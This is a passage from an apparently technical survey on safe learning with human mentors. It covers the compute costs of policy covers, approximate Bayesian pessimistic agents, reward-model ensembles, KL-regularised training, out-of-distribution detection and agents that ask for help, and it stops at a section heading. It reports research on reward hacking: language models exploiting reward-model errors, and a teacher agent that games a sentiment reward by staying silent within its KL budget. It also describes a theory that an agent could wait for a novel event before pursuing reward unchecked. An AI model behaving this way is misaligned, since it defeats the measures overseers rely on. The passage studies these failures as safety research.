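A robot may need many queries to find a policy even when a short program can describe it. The policy with one special cell takes only 33 bits plus a short rule to describe, but the robot may have to query almost all of the ten billion (2^33.2) cells to find it. This is because the number of bits grows with log(1/w), while the number of candidates grows with 1/w. A prior that favours short programs therefore removes the dimensional barrier only when wrong hypotheses soon make wrong predictions in ordinary situations.

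### A posterior inside the similarity method

The similarity-based algorithm also has a computational problem. Its default learner can keep weights on only finitely many policies. The mentor's policy usually comes from an infinite set, so Plaut and colleagues replace that set with a *cover*, a finite list that contains a close match for every policy in the set. In a 1/T-cover, each policy and its match differ on a set of states that has probability at most 1/T under a fixed baseline distribution. If the original set has VC dimension d, such a cover needs at most (41T)^d policies.

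The table gives this limit for a million steps and a computer that processes a billion weights per second.

| VC dimension d | Policies in the cover | Time to go through the list once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 million | 0.04 seconds |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 19 days |
| 3 | 7 × 10^22 | 2 million years |
| 7 | 2 × 10^53 | 6 × 10^36 years |

The last row is for a mentor who drives on whenever some weighted sum of the delivery robot's six coordinates is below a threshold, because the set of linear rules in n coordinates has a VC dimension of n + 1. The basic algorithm adds up the weights before every proposal. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues estimate the running time as at least the size of the cover times T, plus the time to build the cover.

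The list works much like a posterior. With two actions, dividing the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor by e gives the same result as applying Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the cover and the assumption that the mentor follows the true policy 73% of the time. So the approach contains an update of the same form as Bayesian inference, though over policies instead of world-models, even though it was designed to avoid Bayesian inference because of how much computation it takes.

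This posterior needs much less evidence than the conservative imitator's, because it does not have to keep the robot safe. The familiarity check limits the harm from each wrong proposal, so the default learner can follow the weighted average instead of asking about every hypothesis that disagrees. The proof of the default learner's mistake bound uses log(1/w), which is about 123 for d = 7, whereas the imitator's bound would use powers of 1/w.

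The size of the cover also affects how much experience the learner needs. Let σ measure how spread out the states are, so that no group of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under the baseline. For a cover with precision ε, the bound on mistakes when the mentor answers at every step is proportional to

T·ε/σ + d·ln(41/ε).

With ε = 1/T, the first term is 1/σ. If a moving robot's next state always lies in a region that spans a tenth of the range in each of six coordinates, and the robot can reach every part of the space, 1/σ is at least a million. The bound then allows a mistake on every one of a million steps. A cover a million times finer reduces the sum to about 220, but the limit on the number of policies grows from 2 × 10^53 to 2 × 10^95. The designer can thus reduce the experience needed, but only by using far more computation.

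### Searching for the best policy instead

Plaut and colleagues suggest looking for ways to avoid computing the cover, mainly by replacing the list with an *optimisation oracle*, a routine that takes past examples and returns the policy that fits them best. Ordinary machine-learning training does roughly this. Theorists usually count each call to the oracle as one step, however long the training takes.

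An oracle is not enough to make learning fast in general. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, consider a learner that chooses among N policies while an adversary picks the data. An oracle reduces the time the learner needs from proportional to N to about √N, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. If the data are instead independent draws from one distribution, time proportional to log N is enough. For the cover with 2 × 10^53 policies, √N is about 4 × 10^26 operations, which would take a computer doing a billion operations per second about 14 billion years.

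Much faster methods exist when the states are sufficiently spread out. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) and *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) both give algorithms that make one oracle call per step when there are two actions. These algorithms add random noise or artificial examples to the past data and then use the policy that fits best. The randomness keeps one new answer from changing the prediction too much.

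But these methods need more experience. To reach a given average regret, the number of steps grows with 1/σ for the algorithm of Block and colleagues, but only with log(1/σ) for the best possible method, ignoring computation. For the moving robot with n coordinates, 1/σ grows like 10^n, while log(1/σ) grows in proportion to n. Avoiding the cover therefore brings back an exponential dependence on dimension. Block and colleagues also prove that any oracle-based learner that must commit to a policy before it sees the state needs at least about 1/√σ time. They leave open whether a learner that sees the state first can do better.

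The 2022 algorithms also have to draw samples from the baseline distribution. Voitovych, Block and colleagues removed this requirement in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (October 2026), even for data that no policy fits perfectly. Their algorithm does not require σ or the length of the run as input, and its regret grows roughly as d·√(T/σ).

This is an advance, but it does not yet make the safe learner practical. Leaving out constants, the new bound for d = 7, σ = 0.1 and a million steps is about 22,000 mistakes, compared with about 130 for the cover. If some policy predicts the mentor perfectly, Voitovych and colleagues can reduce the dependence on d, but the bound still grows with √T, and the safety proof of Plaut and colleagues needs a bound that grows more slowly. An algorithm that made one oracle call per step and a logarithmic number of mistakes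 would remove most of the computation from the similarity route, though the robot would still have to cover the space with queries.

### Who pays

Money helps only so much while the computing power or the number of answers a robot needs grows exponentially. A thousand times more computing power lets a robot that lists every combination consider ten more yes-or-no facts, and a thousand times more answers lets a robot that covers a grid handle three more coordinates. However, it is much easier to get a thousand times more computing power than a thousand times more answers.

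A developer can rent more machines, run them in parallel, do much of the computation before the robot enters the building, and copy the results to every later robot. A mentor answers one question at a time, often while the robot waits. Hiring more mentors helps if they would all act alike, since the theorems assume a single fixed policy, but each must also be trustworthy enough to serve as the standard for safety.

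Experience is hard to obtain for a different reason. A simulator can turn computing power into experience, but only if it accurately represents the situations that matter. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. They doubt that any simulation could anticipate what so many different clients need, and nobody can restart a relationship with a real client. Similarly, a simulated building contains only the hazards that someone thought to include.

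## Approximate Bayesian reasoning in practice

Since no robot can run the pessimistic agent exactly, engineers have to approximate it. To preserve the safety guarantee, an approximation must keep μ_E in the top set, where μ_E is the copy of the true world in which rewards stop once the event E happens. The approximation can get the weight of μ_E somewhat wrong, and the largest allowable error can be calculated.

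### How much error the guarantee can absorb

In the proof by Cohen and Hutter, μ_E belongs to the top set whenever its posterior weight exceeds 1 − β. Suppose an approximation may underestimate that weight, but never by more than a factor c. Then μ_E is certain to stay in the top set while its true weight exceeds c·(1 − β), and the bound on the chance of failure becomes

c·(1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)).

A designer who knows c can restore the original bound by dividing 1 − β by c. In the earlier example, where μ_E had a prior weight of 0.001, β = 0.99999 limited the chance of failure to 1%. If the estimated weight may be ten times too low, β = 0.999999 gives the same protection. The robot is no less safe, but it is more cautious and asks more often. Overestimating the weight of μ_E has a similar effect.

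The repair fails if the approximation drops μ_E altogether. The estimated weight of μ_E is then 0, so no finite c covers the error and no β below 1 restores μ_E. The designer gets no warning, because the robot's predictions can remain excellent until E happens.

The factor c must also hold for the whole run. If a method understates the likelihood of μ_E by 1% at every step, relative to the likelihoods of its rivals, the error in the odds grows to a factor of about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. Many accuracy guarantees limit the difference between the estimate and the truth, not their ratio. A method that gets every weight right to within 0.1 percentage points may round a weight of 0.001 down to 0.

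### An early universal agent

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents the first practical approximation of AIXI, Hutter's ideal Bayesian agent. The approximation replaces AIXI's set of all programs with *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit of the history from the last few bits. One tree might use only the last bit, while another also uses the two bits before it if the last bit was a 1.

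There are about 210 billion such trees with a depth of up to six bits. Context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian average over all of them by updating only seven nodes per bit. Each node counts the zeros and ones that followed its context. After a zeros and b ones, it estimates the probability that the next bit is a one as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). The algorithm gives equal prior weight to stopping at that node and to looking one bit further back.

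The agent plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*. It simulates possible futures with its model and runs more simulations of actions that have looked promising so far. The estimated values converge to the correct ones for that model as the number of simulations grows.

The agent came close to optimal play on eight small problems, including a maze and a simplified form of poker. In one of them, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's position with 85% accuracy. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. For this problem, the agent needed 25,000 steps of experience and about 11 seconds of search per action. It also learned to find food and flee from ghosts in a version of Pacman with 10^60 possible states.

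These results show that an approximate Bayesian agent can learn to act well, but this one did not learn safely. In the tiger problem, the agent acted at random with a probability that started at 99% and fell by 0.01% of its current value at each step. Over 25,000 steps, that amounts to about 9,100 random actions, about a third of which would have opened the tiger's door. The published scores come from test periods without random exploration, so they exclude these roughly 3,000 encounters with the tiger.

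The agent also fails the test for a different reason. It updates its mixture exactly, but the mixture does not contain μ_E. A tree assigns probability 1/2 to each value of the next bit in a context that has not occurred before, so no tree predicts with certainty that an untried action will end all reward.

Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their trees cannot handle realistic images or sound, and that fully Bayesian exploration takes too much computation, so they added random actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes a later design, Self-AIXI, that avoids exhaustive search by learning to predict its own actions. Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to learn a correct world-model.

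### Posteriors over neural networks

Neural networks can handle images, but they make the posterior harder to represent. A network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, and a Bayesian would keep a probability distribution over all their possible values. Engineers usually approximate this distribution with a handful of networks or a simple formula.

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If their predictions about a grey door differ, the robot can treat the difference as uncertainty, and a pessimistic robot can act on the worst prediction. The table shows how often an ensemble would include a dangerous hypothesis if its members were independent draws from the true posterior.

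| Posterior weight of the danger | Chance that at least one of 5 members represents it | Members needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 90 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 4,600 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | about 4.6 million |

Real ensembles may do worse, because training tends to lead their members to similar solutions. Sampling methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draw networks in proportion to their posterior probability, but they need much more computation, and the numbers in the table still apply. Drawing a new sample for each decision does not help much. With 4,600 draws each time, a robot that faces 100 such decisions has a 63% chance of missing the danger at least once.

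*Variational* methods instead choose a simple distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjust it to resemble the posterior. They usually minimise the *KL divergence* from the simple distribution to the posterior. This is the average, under the simple distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the posterior's. Suppose the posterior has two clusters of networks, and the smaller one, which has a probability of 0.1%, predicts a stairwell. A distribution that matches the larger cluster exactly and ignores the smaller one has a divergence of only ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001. Including the networks that predict a stairwell could therefore barely lower the divergence.

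More accurate inference does not always give better predictions. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that networks averaged over an accurate posterior can do worse than an ordinary network when the inputs differ from the training data. This can happen when an input was always 0 in training. The data then don't constrain the weight attached to that input, so its posterior is the same as its prior. When the input is no longer 0, the averaged networks add an arbitrary amount to their predictions. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the unused weight towards 0, so the change has little or no effect on the network's predictions.

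This is a weakness of Bayesian averaging for classifying noisy images, but it is less clearly a fault in a robot that can ask for help. Suppose every floor in the training data was dry, so slipperiness was always 0, and the robot expects to stop 1 metre from the stairs. The ordinary network predicts the same margin on a wet floor. If the unknown weight has a standard deviation of 1 and slipperiness is now 1, the Bayesian prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre, which implies a 16% chance of falling. This forecast is poor, but a risk that high is a good reason for the robot to ask for help. Izmailov and colleagues also propose priors that reduce the weights on directions in which the training data hardly vary. Such priors make predictions more robust to noise, but here they would remove the uncertainty that alerts the robot to the danger.

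### Experiments with pessimism

The best evidence for pessimism with learned models comes from simulated robots. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) presents LAMBDA, an agent that draws several world models from an approximate posterior and uses a pessimistic estimate of how much danger a policy will cause. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, LAMBDA needed less experience than earlier methods and kept to the safety limit better.

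However, that benchmark limits only the average cost, usually to 25 units per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot that touches a hazard on one step in 40 can still comply. The agent also learns about hazards by running into them. The experiment therefore shows that pessimism can reduce frequent, recoverable errors, but it does not test whether an agent would avoid an error that nobody has ever made.

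Similar results exist for language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. Too much of this training makes the language model exploit the reward model's mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues scored each answer with several reward models and used the lowest score, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Both methods greatly reduced this exploitation, and in some experiments almost eliminated it.

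Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also found a benefit from ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*, but the language model could still exploit errors that every reward model shared. Taking the lowest score doesn't help if all the scores are too high. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage. This suggests that designers should make ensemble members as different as they can, though there is no guarantee that any member will be right about a new danger.

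Even a perfect safety record is weak evidence that catastrophes are rare unless the test is very long. If a robot completes 20 independent runs without a catastrophe, its chance of catastrophe per run could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to the imitator that recommended restaurants for 20 runs without losing a client. To show that the chance is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a catastrophe, all under the conditions in which the robot will work.

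### Networks that update as they read

In amortised inference, one network learns to give the posterior's predictions directly. The designer repeatedly draws an environment from the prior, generates a sequence of observations from it, and trains the network to predict each next observation. A network that minimised the average loss perfectly would give the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture. After training, the network's weights stay fixed. When the robot enters a real building, the network takes the recent history as input, and its computation replaces Bayes' rule.

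Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied this to Solomonoff's prior. They trained standard networks on the output of randomly generated programs, and their results suggest that such data can teach a network general prediction strategies. The networks included transformers, the type behind most language models. According to *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), the transformers were often the best of the tested networks on sequences up to the training length, but often the worst on longer ones. This may be because of how they encoded positions, since they had never seen positions beyond 256. A robot that runs longer than its training sequences could face the same problem.

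Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much a small training error affects predictions. Let η be the network's excess loss over the exact mixture, in bits per sequence. They measure prediction error as the sum of squared differences between predicted and true probabilities over the whole sequence. The approximation adds an error of at most order η on average across environments, weighted by their priors. In a single environment with prior weight w, it can add an error of order η/w.

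Suppose one simulated building in a million has yellow warning signs at the entrance, and the signs identify the building. If the network assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome for the next 10,000 yes-or-no observations there, its average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits per sequence. If the true observations are certain, these predictions add about 5,000 to the squared error in that building, whereas the exact mixture's total error there is at most about 14. The difference would not show up on a benchmark of ordinary buildings.

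By the same arithmetic, training may fail to preserve small probabilities of disaster. Suppose the exact posterior gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall behind a grey door, and the network gives 1 in 1,000,000. This underestimate raises the expected loss at that prediction by about 0.009 bits. If only one training sequence in 1,000 contains such a door, the average loss rises by about 0.000009 bits.

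Li and Teng also suggest adding synthetic data for rare but important tasks. Their bound depends on the weight an environment had in training, so generating a thousand times more buildings with a particular hazard makes the penalty in those buildings about a thousand times smaller. This is a partial remedy, because it works only for hazards that somebody has thought of.

A network trained on finitely many sequences may do worse still, because it can assign zero probability to an event absent from its training data. The KL divergence from the mixture is then infinite. Li and Teng can still bound the average error with a weaker measure of approximation, but the network can satisfy that bound and still assign the event zero probability.

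The predictor that Bengio and colleagues are designing at the research organisation LawZero would also learn to output posterior probabilities. It can answer immediately, or it can average over relevant statements proposed by a second component, the Explainer. For the grey door, the Explainer might propose "the building has a basement". This slower mode could recover hypotheses that a quick answer misses, but only if the Explainer proposes them.

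The guardrail in this design compares the log-odds of harm from answering or acting with the log-odds of harm from abstaining. Log-odds depend on ratios, so the predictor has to estimate small probabilities to within a multiplicative factor, as in the test for μ_E. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 for abstaining and 1 in 1,000 for opening the door, the door's log-odds are higher by 2.3. Underestimating the door's risk a thousandfold would make opening it look safer than abstaining. As of July 2026, the design specified requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that turns ordinary text into evidence the predictor can use.

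### Planning with an approximate posterior

An agent that plans with a learned model faces a further difficulty, because it chooses the situations in which it relies on the model. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's result to this case. If the agent reaches a situation κ times as often as the policy that produced the training data did, the added prediction error can be of the order of κ·η/w. For example, κ is 100 if the agent always opens doors that the training policy opened 1% of the time. In the building with yellow signs, the same training error could then allow a million random guesses instead of 10,000.

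The two kinds of rarity do not always multiply. If nothing in the history has yet distinguished the rare environment from the others, its prior weight adds no penalty, and only κ matters. The full penalty applies when the robot does something rare after seeing evidence that it is in a rare building, such as the yellow signs.

The training loss does not constrain a model's predictions about actions the training policy never tried. Suppose a safe route succeeds half the time, and an untried door leads to success one time in ten. A model can predict every training run as well as possible and still give the door a 90% chance of success. An agent that planned with this model would choose the door and lose 0.4 in expected reward. Optimisation makes such errors more likely to matter, because a planner picks the actions its model rates highest, and overrated actions are more likely to be among them.

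Suwandi also bounds the error in a policy's value when total reward is between 0 and 1. The error is at most √(0.35·c·η) plus the probability of reaching a situation that the policy visits more than c times as often as the training policy did. With η = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.06 for c = 1 and 0.59 for c = 100. To reduce it to 0.01 for c = 100, training would have to bring the excess loss η below about 0.000003 bits per episode. The bound applies to value under the Bayesian mixture, so it doesn't guarantee good performance in any particular rare environment.

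This work was partly a response to *Golden Handcuffs*, a 2026 design by Ebtekar and Cohen for a pessimistic universal agent that hands control to a mentor when its expected value is too low. *Golden Handcuffs* left computable approximations to future work. Suwandi derives a margin that makes an approximate agent defer whenever the exact one would, over a limited number of steps. The required margin grows as the history becomes less probable, so it is largest in unusual situations. An approximate agent that defers at the same times as the exact one may still fail to avoid events that the exact one avoids, because it can choose different actions when it doesn't defer.

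### Staying close to an imitator

A designer could instead train an agent to seek reward while staying close to a model that imitates trusted people. Developers of language models commonly do this by penalising KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is large when the agent often does things the original model would almost never do.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the original model is a Bayesian imitator. Any hypothesis about how the mentor behaves can be turned into a new one by adding a clause that after some unprecedented event E, the mentor will do whatever earns the most reward. Until E happens, the new hypothesis fits the data exactly as well as the old one. If the clause takes 20 bits to write, the imitator must give the new hypothesis about a millionth of the old one's weight.

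An agent that waits for E can then pursue reward without restraint with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per step over a million steps. More training data hardly helps, because there is always some simple event that has not happened yet. The added clause has the same form as the one in μ_E, but a hypothesis with such a clause allows the robot to act here, whereas it keeps the robot from acting in the pessimistic agent.

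To look for this effect, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a simulated student. Both used Mixtral, an open language model, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited the agent's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for a whole conversation.

The agent learned to stay silent because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and because further silence added very little divergence once the conversation had gone quiet. A divergence limit of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. Another language model that compared transcripts preferred the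 original model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

This is good evidence that an agent can use a small total budget to switch to a simple, unwanted pattern of behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the full theory, because a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe and, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, their systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They also acknowledge that silence was simple, but not because it maximised reward.

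As an alternative, they suggest measuring divergence from the conservative imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the mentor assigns it. If the mentor's true policy is among the credible models, this probability is never higher than the mentor's own. An agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to the mentor. If the mentor would never take an action, the agent cannot take it either. Where no action is allowed, the agent has to ask for help.

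The conservative imitator may be easier to approximate than the pessimistic agent. It needs an accurate model of the mentor, which the data support, whereas the pessimistic agent needs a model that predicts a hypothetical disaster the data cannot confirm. But the data may also fit models that have agreed with the mentor so far and differ in the next unusual situation, and an ensemble of only those models would give no protection. Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable way to approximate the conservative imitator. They consider ensembles a possible step towards one, but where catastrophes are possible, they hesitate to recommend ensembles without a strong argument that the members cover every relevant part of the posterior.

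## Learned similarity in practice

The similarity-based learner has to approximate too. Plaut and colleagues assume that the robot can compute the exact distance between its current state and the nearest relevant query. But a robot that sees a building through a camera has to learn these distances from data, so they will contain errors. The algorithm can tolerate some errors, and we can calculate how much they worsen its performance.

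### What a learned distance must preserve

Suppose the learned distance is sometimes too small, but never by more than a factor c. When the robot finds a stored answer within its threshold ε, the true distance may be as large as cε. Each wrong proposal can then add c times as much risk, so the bound on the total added risk is c times as large. In the earlier one-dimensional example, c = 2 would raise the bound for a million steps from about 3% to about 6%.

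If the distance is instead too large by up to a factor c, the robot asks more often but is no less safe. Two stored states with the same action may now be as close as ε/c, and a space with n dimensions has room for up to c^n times as many of them. With six coordinates, an error of 10% multiplies this part of the query bound by 1.8, and a factor of 2 multiplies it by 64. With ten coordinates, the multipliers are 2.6 and 1,024. The delivery robot, which has six coordinates, needed about 139,000 queries to cover its space in a run of a million steps. Multiplying that by 64 gives almost nine million, so the bound would no longer rule out asking at every step.

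A designer who knows that distances may be too small by a factor c can divide ε by c. This restores the bound on risk but can again multiply the number of queries by c^n. If distances can be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the combined effect with six coordinates is to multiply the queries by 4^6, or 4,096. A known error that scales all distances by the same factor requires no extra queries, since it only changes the unit of measurement.

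If the learned distance between a safe state and a dangerous one is 0, no choice of ε helps, because no finite c covers that error.

### Missed dangers over a long run

The robot uses distances only to decide whether a state is unlike those seen before, a task called *out-of-distribution detection*. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption of exact distances to having a perfect detector, which they call "a major open problem".

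Let p be the chance, at each step, that the robot is in a dangerous state that its detector wrongly calls familiar. The expected number of such errors over T steps is pT. If p is one in a million, the robot will make one such error on average in a million steps. Keeping the expected number below 0.01 over the same run requires p to be below one in 100 million. For the expected number to shrink as the planned run gets longer, p must fall faster than 1/T. If a detector has a fixed, nonzero error rate, the expected number instead grows with T and exceeds any limit in a long enough run.

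The number p is the rate at which such dangers occur multiplied by the share of them the detector misses. With ten spills in a million steps, as in the earlier example, the detector may miss at most 0.1% of them. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 spills without a miss. That is feasible in a laboratory, but only for dangers the tester knows how to stage.

### Nearest neighbours among learned features

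Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested a detector that resembles the robot's familiarity check. It starts from a network that has learned to classify images, and works as follows:

1. It runs every training image through the network and keeps the numbers that the next-to-last layer computes, called *features*. There are 512 of them in the smaller network and 2,048 in the larger one.
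2. It rescales each list of features to length 1.
3. For a new image, it measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image.
4. It calls the image unfamiliar if that distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold lets through 95% of familiar images, so nobody needs examples of unfamiliar ones to set it.

The researchers used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and k = 1,000 for the much larger ImageNet. An image therefore counts as familiar only if many training images are close to it, whereas the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues requires only one close stored answer.

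| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Share wrongly called familiar |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar photographs of other classes | 38.8% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 15.6% |
| ImageNet | Plants and animals | 30.2% |
| ImageNet | Places | 59.2% |

Across the standard sets of unfamiliar images, the detector missed an average of 11.1% for CIFAR-10 and 38.5% for ImageNet. Asking at random on 5% of inputs would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so the detector is useful, but it is far from accurate enough for the robot. If it missed spills at the ImageNet rate, p would be about 3.8 in a million, and the robot would drive into about four of its ten spills without asking. Its chance of recognising all ten would be below 1%, compared with 31% at the CIFAR-10 rate.

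These rates are from 2022 and are for photographs, not hazards in buildings. A missed spill does not always lead to a fall, since the robot's proposed action may be safe anyway. Still, a miss rate of 0.1% would be 110 times lower than the CIFAR-10 average and 385 times lower than the ImageNet average.

The features matter as much as the distance rule. Training the network to place images of the same class close together reduced the average miss rate from 29% to 11% for CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 38% for ImageNet. Limiting unusually large feature values reduced the ImageNet rate further, to 26%. Without the rescaling in step 2, the ImageNet detector missed almost everything.

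False alarms are a separate problem because they keep the query rate from approaching zero. A detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs causes 50,000 unnecessary queries in every million steps. The robot can reduce false alarms by adding each state it has asked about to its collection of familiar ones, as the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues does. Searching a large collection is practical. Sun and colleagues needed about ten milliseconds per image with all of ImageNet, and the miss rate barely changed when they kept only 1% of the training images.

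### When unfamiliar inputs can be recognised

A detector has to learn from familiar inputs alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when this is possible and prove that it fails in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, if wet and dry floors sometimes produce identical images, the best response to such an image depends on how common wet floors are, which a detector trained only on dry floors cannot learn.

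Detection can fail even without any overlap. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and look for conditions under which detection succeeds. They had conjectured that, when a perfect detector exists, detection succeeds if the set of candidate detectors is simple enough to have a finite VC dimension.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved this conjecture with a set of detectors that has VC dimension 1. Each detector accepts every point on a line from 0 to 1 except one, which is the unfamiliar input. A finite sample of familiar points leaves infinitely many places where the unfamiliar point could be. To reject it in every case, a detector must reject every point outside the sample, including nearly all the familiar ones.

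They also prove that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, and the learner knows only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, no detector can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α). When α is 10%, this bound is 9%. A detector that labels every input familiar has an error rate of 10%, so learning hardly helps in the worst case.

A detector can do much better if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. It can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it rejects few familiar ones. If the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, although that number can still grow exponentially with dimension.

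A careful mentor can create such a gap. The mentor who turned back two metres before the edge of the staircase left a gap of at least 1.95 metres. If the robot copies the nearest stored answer within 1.9 metres, and asks when there is none, it never drives over the edge. A floor of 50 by 20 metres has room for only about 400 points that are more than 1.9 metres apart, so the robot makes at most about 400 queries, however long it runs. This works because only two coordinates matter and the robot measures them exactly.

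Garov and Chaudhuri also show that a gap is not always necessary. If the probability density of unfamiliar inputs changes gradually, few of them lie very close to familiar ones, and small balls are enough. But the detector's error rate is then low but not zero, so the expected number of errors again grows with the length of the run.

Many practical detectors rely on some separation of this kind, and many benchmarks have it. That may explain why detection works better in experiments than the impossibility results suggest. It also fits the results for CIFAR-10, where the detector missed far more images of similar objects than of house numbers.

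### Agents that ask after getting stuck

Experiments with agents test the timing of requests for help as well as the detector, because a late request can be as useless as none. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that ask for help once they are stuck, for example after a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. A classifier estimates whether the agent can still return to where it started. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks a person to reset the environment.

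The person also tells the agent which of its recent states were irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too, so the agent can find the first one by binary search. For a history of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 answers from the person.

The table shows the four simulated tasks in *When to Ask for Help*.

| Task | Irreversible event | Resets | Answers about states |
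|---|---|---|---|
| Find a way through a maze | Falling into a trench | Fixed, every 500 steps | 3,260 |
| Put a mug in its place | Dropping it outside the marked area | 80 | 1,021 |
| Insert a peg | Dropping it off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Run at a set speed | Flipping over | About 750 | 8,748 |

Safe-learning methods that need an answer at every step used 200,000 answers in the maze and three million in the running task. In the mug and peg tasks, the agent asked for a reset about once every 25,000 steps, and Xie and colleagues report up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods.

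This greatly reduces the need for supervision, but it does not prevent catastrophes, because the agent learns which states are irreversible by entering them. In the maze, it even learned faster when it moved at random after getting stuck, because it then saw more irreversible states. A delivery robot that fell down a staircase could ask for help in the same way, but the fall would already have broken it.

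### Agents that ask beforehand

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether an agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and an agent without help tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. The mentor that the agent could ask for help was a second agent, trained on the test levels.

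The researchers first let the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. They tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels, and with each one the agent did better than with no help, even when it asked rarely. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unusual place.

They then used Deep SVDD, a detector that learns a small sphere around familiar inputs and flags whatever falls outside it. It did better than the uncertainty measures when applied to the agent's internal features, but only slightly better when applied to the raw image. Yet asking at random, at the same overall rate, clearly beat the uncertainty measures and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

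Random asking probably works here because it often brings in the mentor early in the level. If a coin is in view for 20 steps and the agent asks on 10% of steps, it has an 88% chance of asking at least once while it can see the coin. A robot that asks at the same rate but has only one step in which to ask before it drives over an edge has a 10% chance of asking in time. Good results for random asking in a game therefore don't justify relying on it for a robot near a staircase.

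To find out what a better rule could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the test levels. Both did far better than all the other methods, and better than the mentor alone. The rule that used the image queried the mentor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used only the agent's features queried the mentor on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to query near ledges, where coins often were. This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin.

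*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems beyond the game CoinRun. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent never met the expert during training, and at each test step it had to decide whether to act itself or let the expert act. Its score was the reward it earned minus a penalty for every step the expert took, combined over several penalty sizes.

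No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple measures of the agent's uncertainty significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, a detector of unusual inputs, in 10 environments. The comparison therefore does not support a general preference for such detectors.

Each method also needs a threshold for asking the expert, which the designer cannot tune on unseen test tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulated the test by training a weaker agent on fewer tasks and using the original agent as the expert. This worked well, and replacing the simulation with the real test conditions usually brought little improvement. The larger weakness was that the methods could only compare one score with a threshold. Rules trained on the test tasks did much better in 10 environments.

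The simulation requires the designer to know roughly how badly the agent will perform on the new tasks, and the researchers left out environments where they could not build a suitable weaker agent. Their score also measures average reward, so it does not show how often a method would prevent rare, fatal errors.

### Dangers that look familiar and novelties that are harmless

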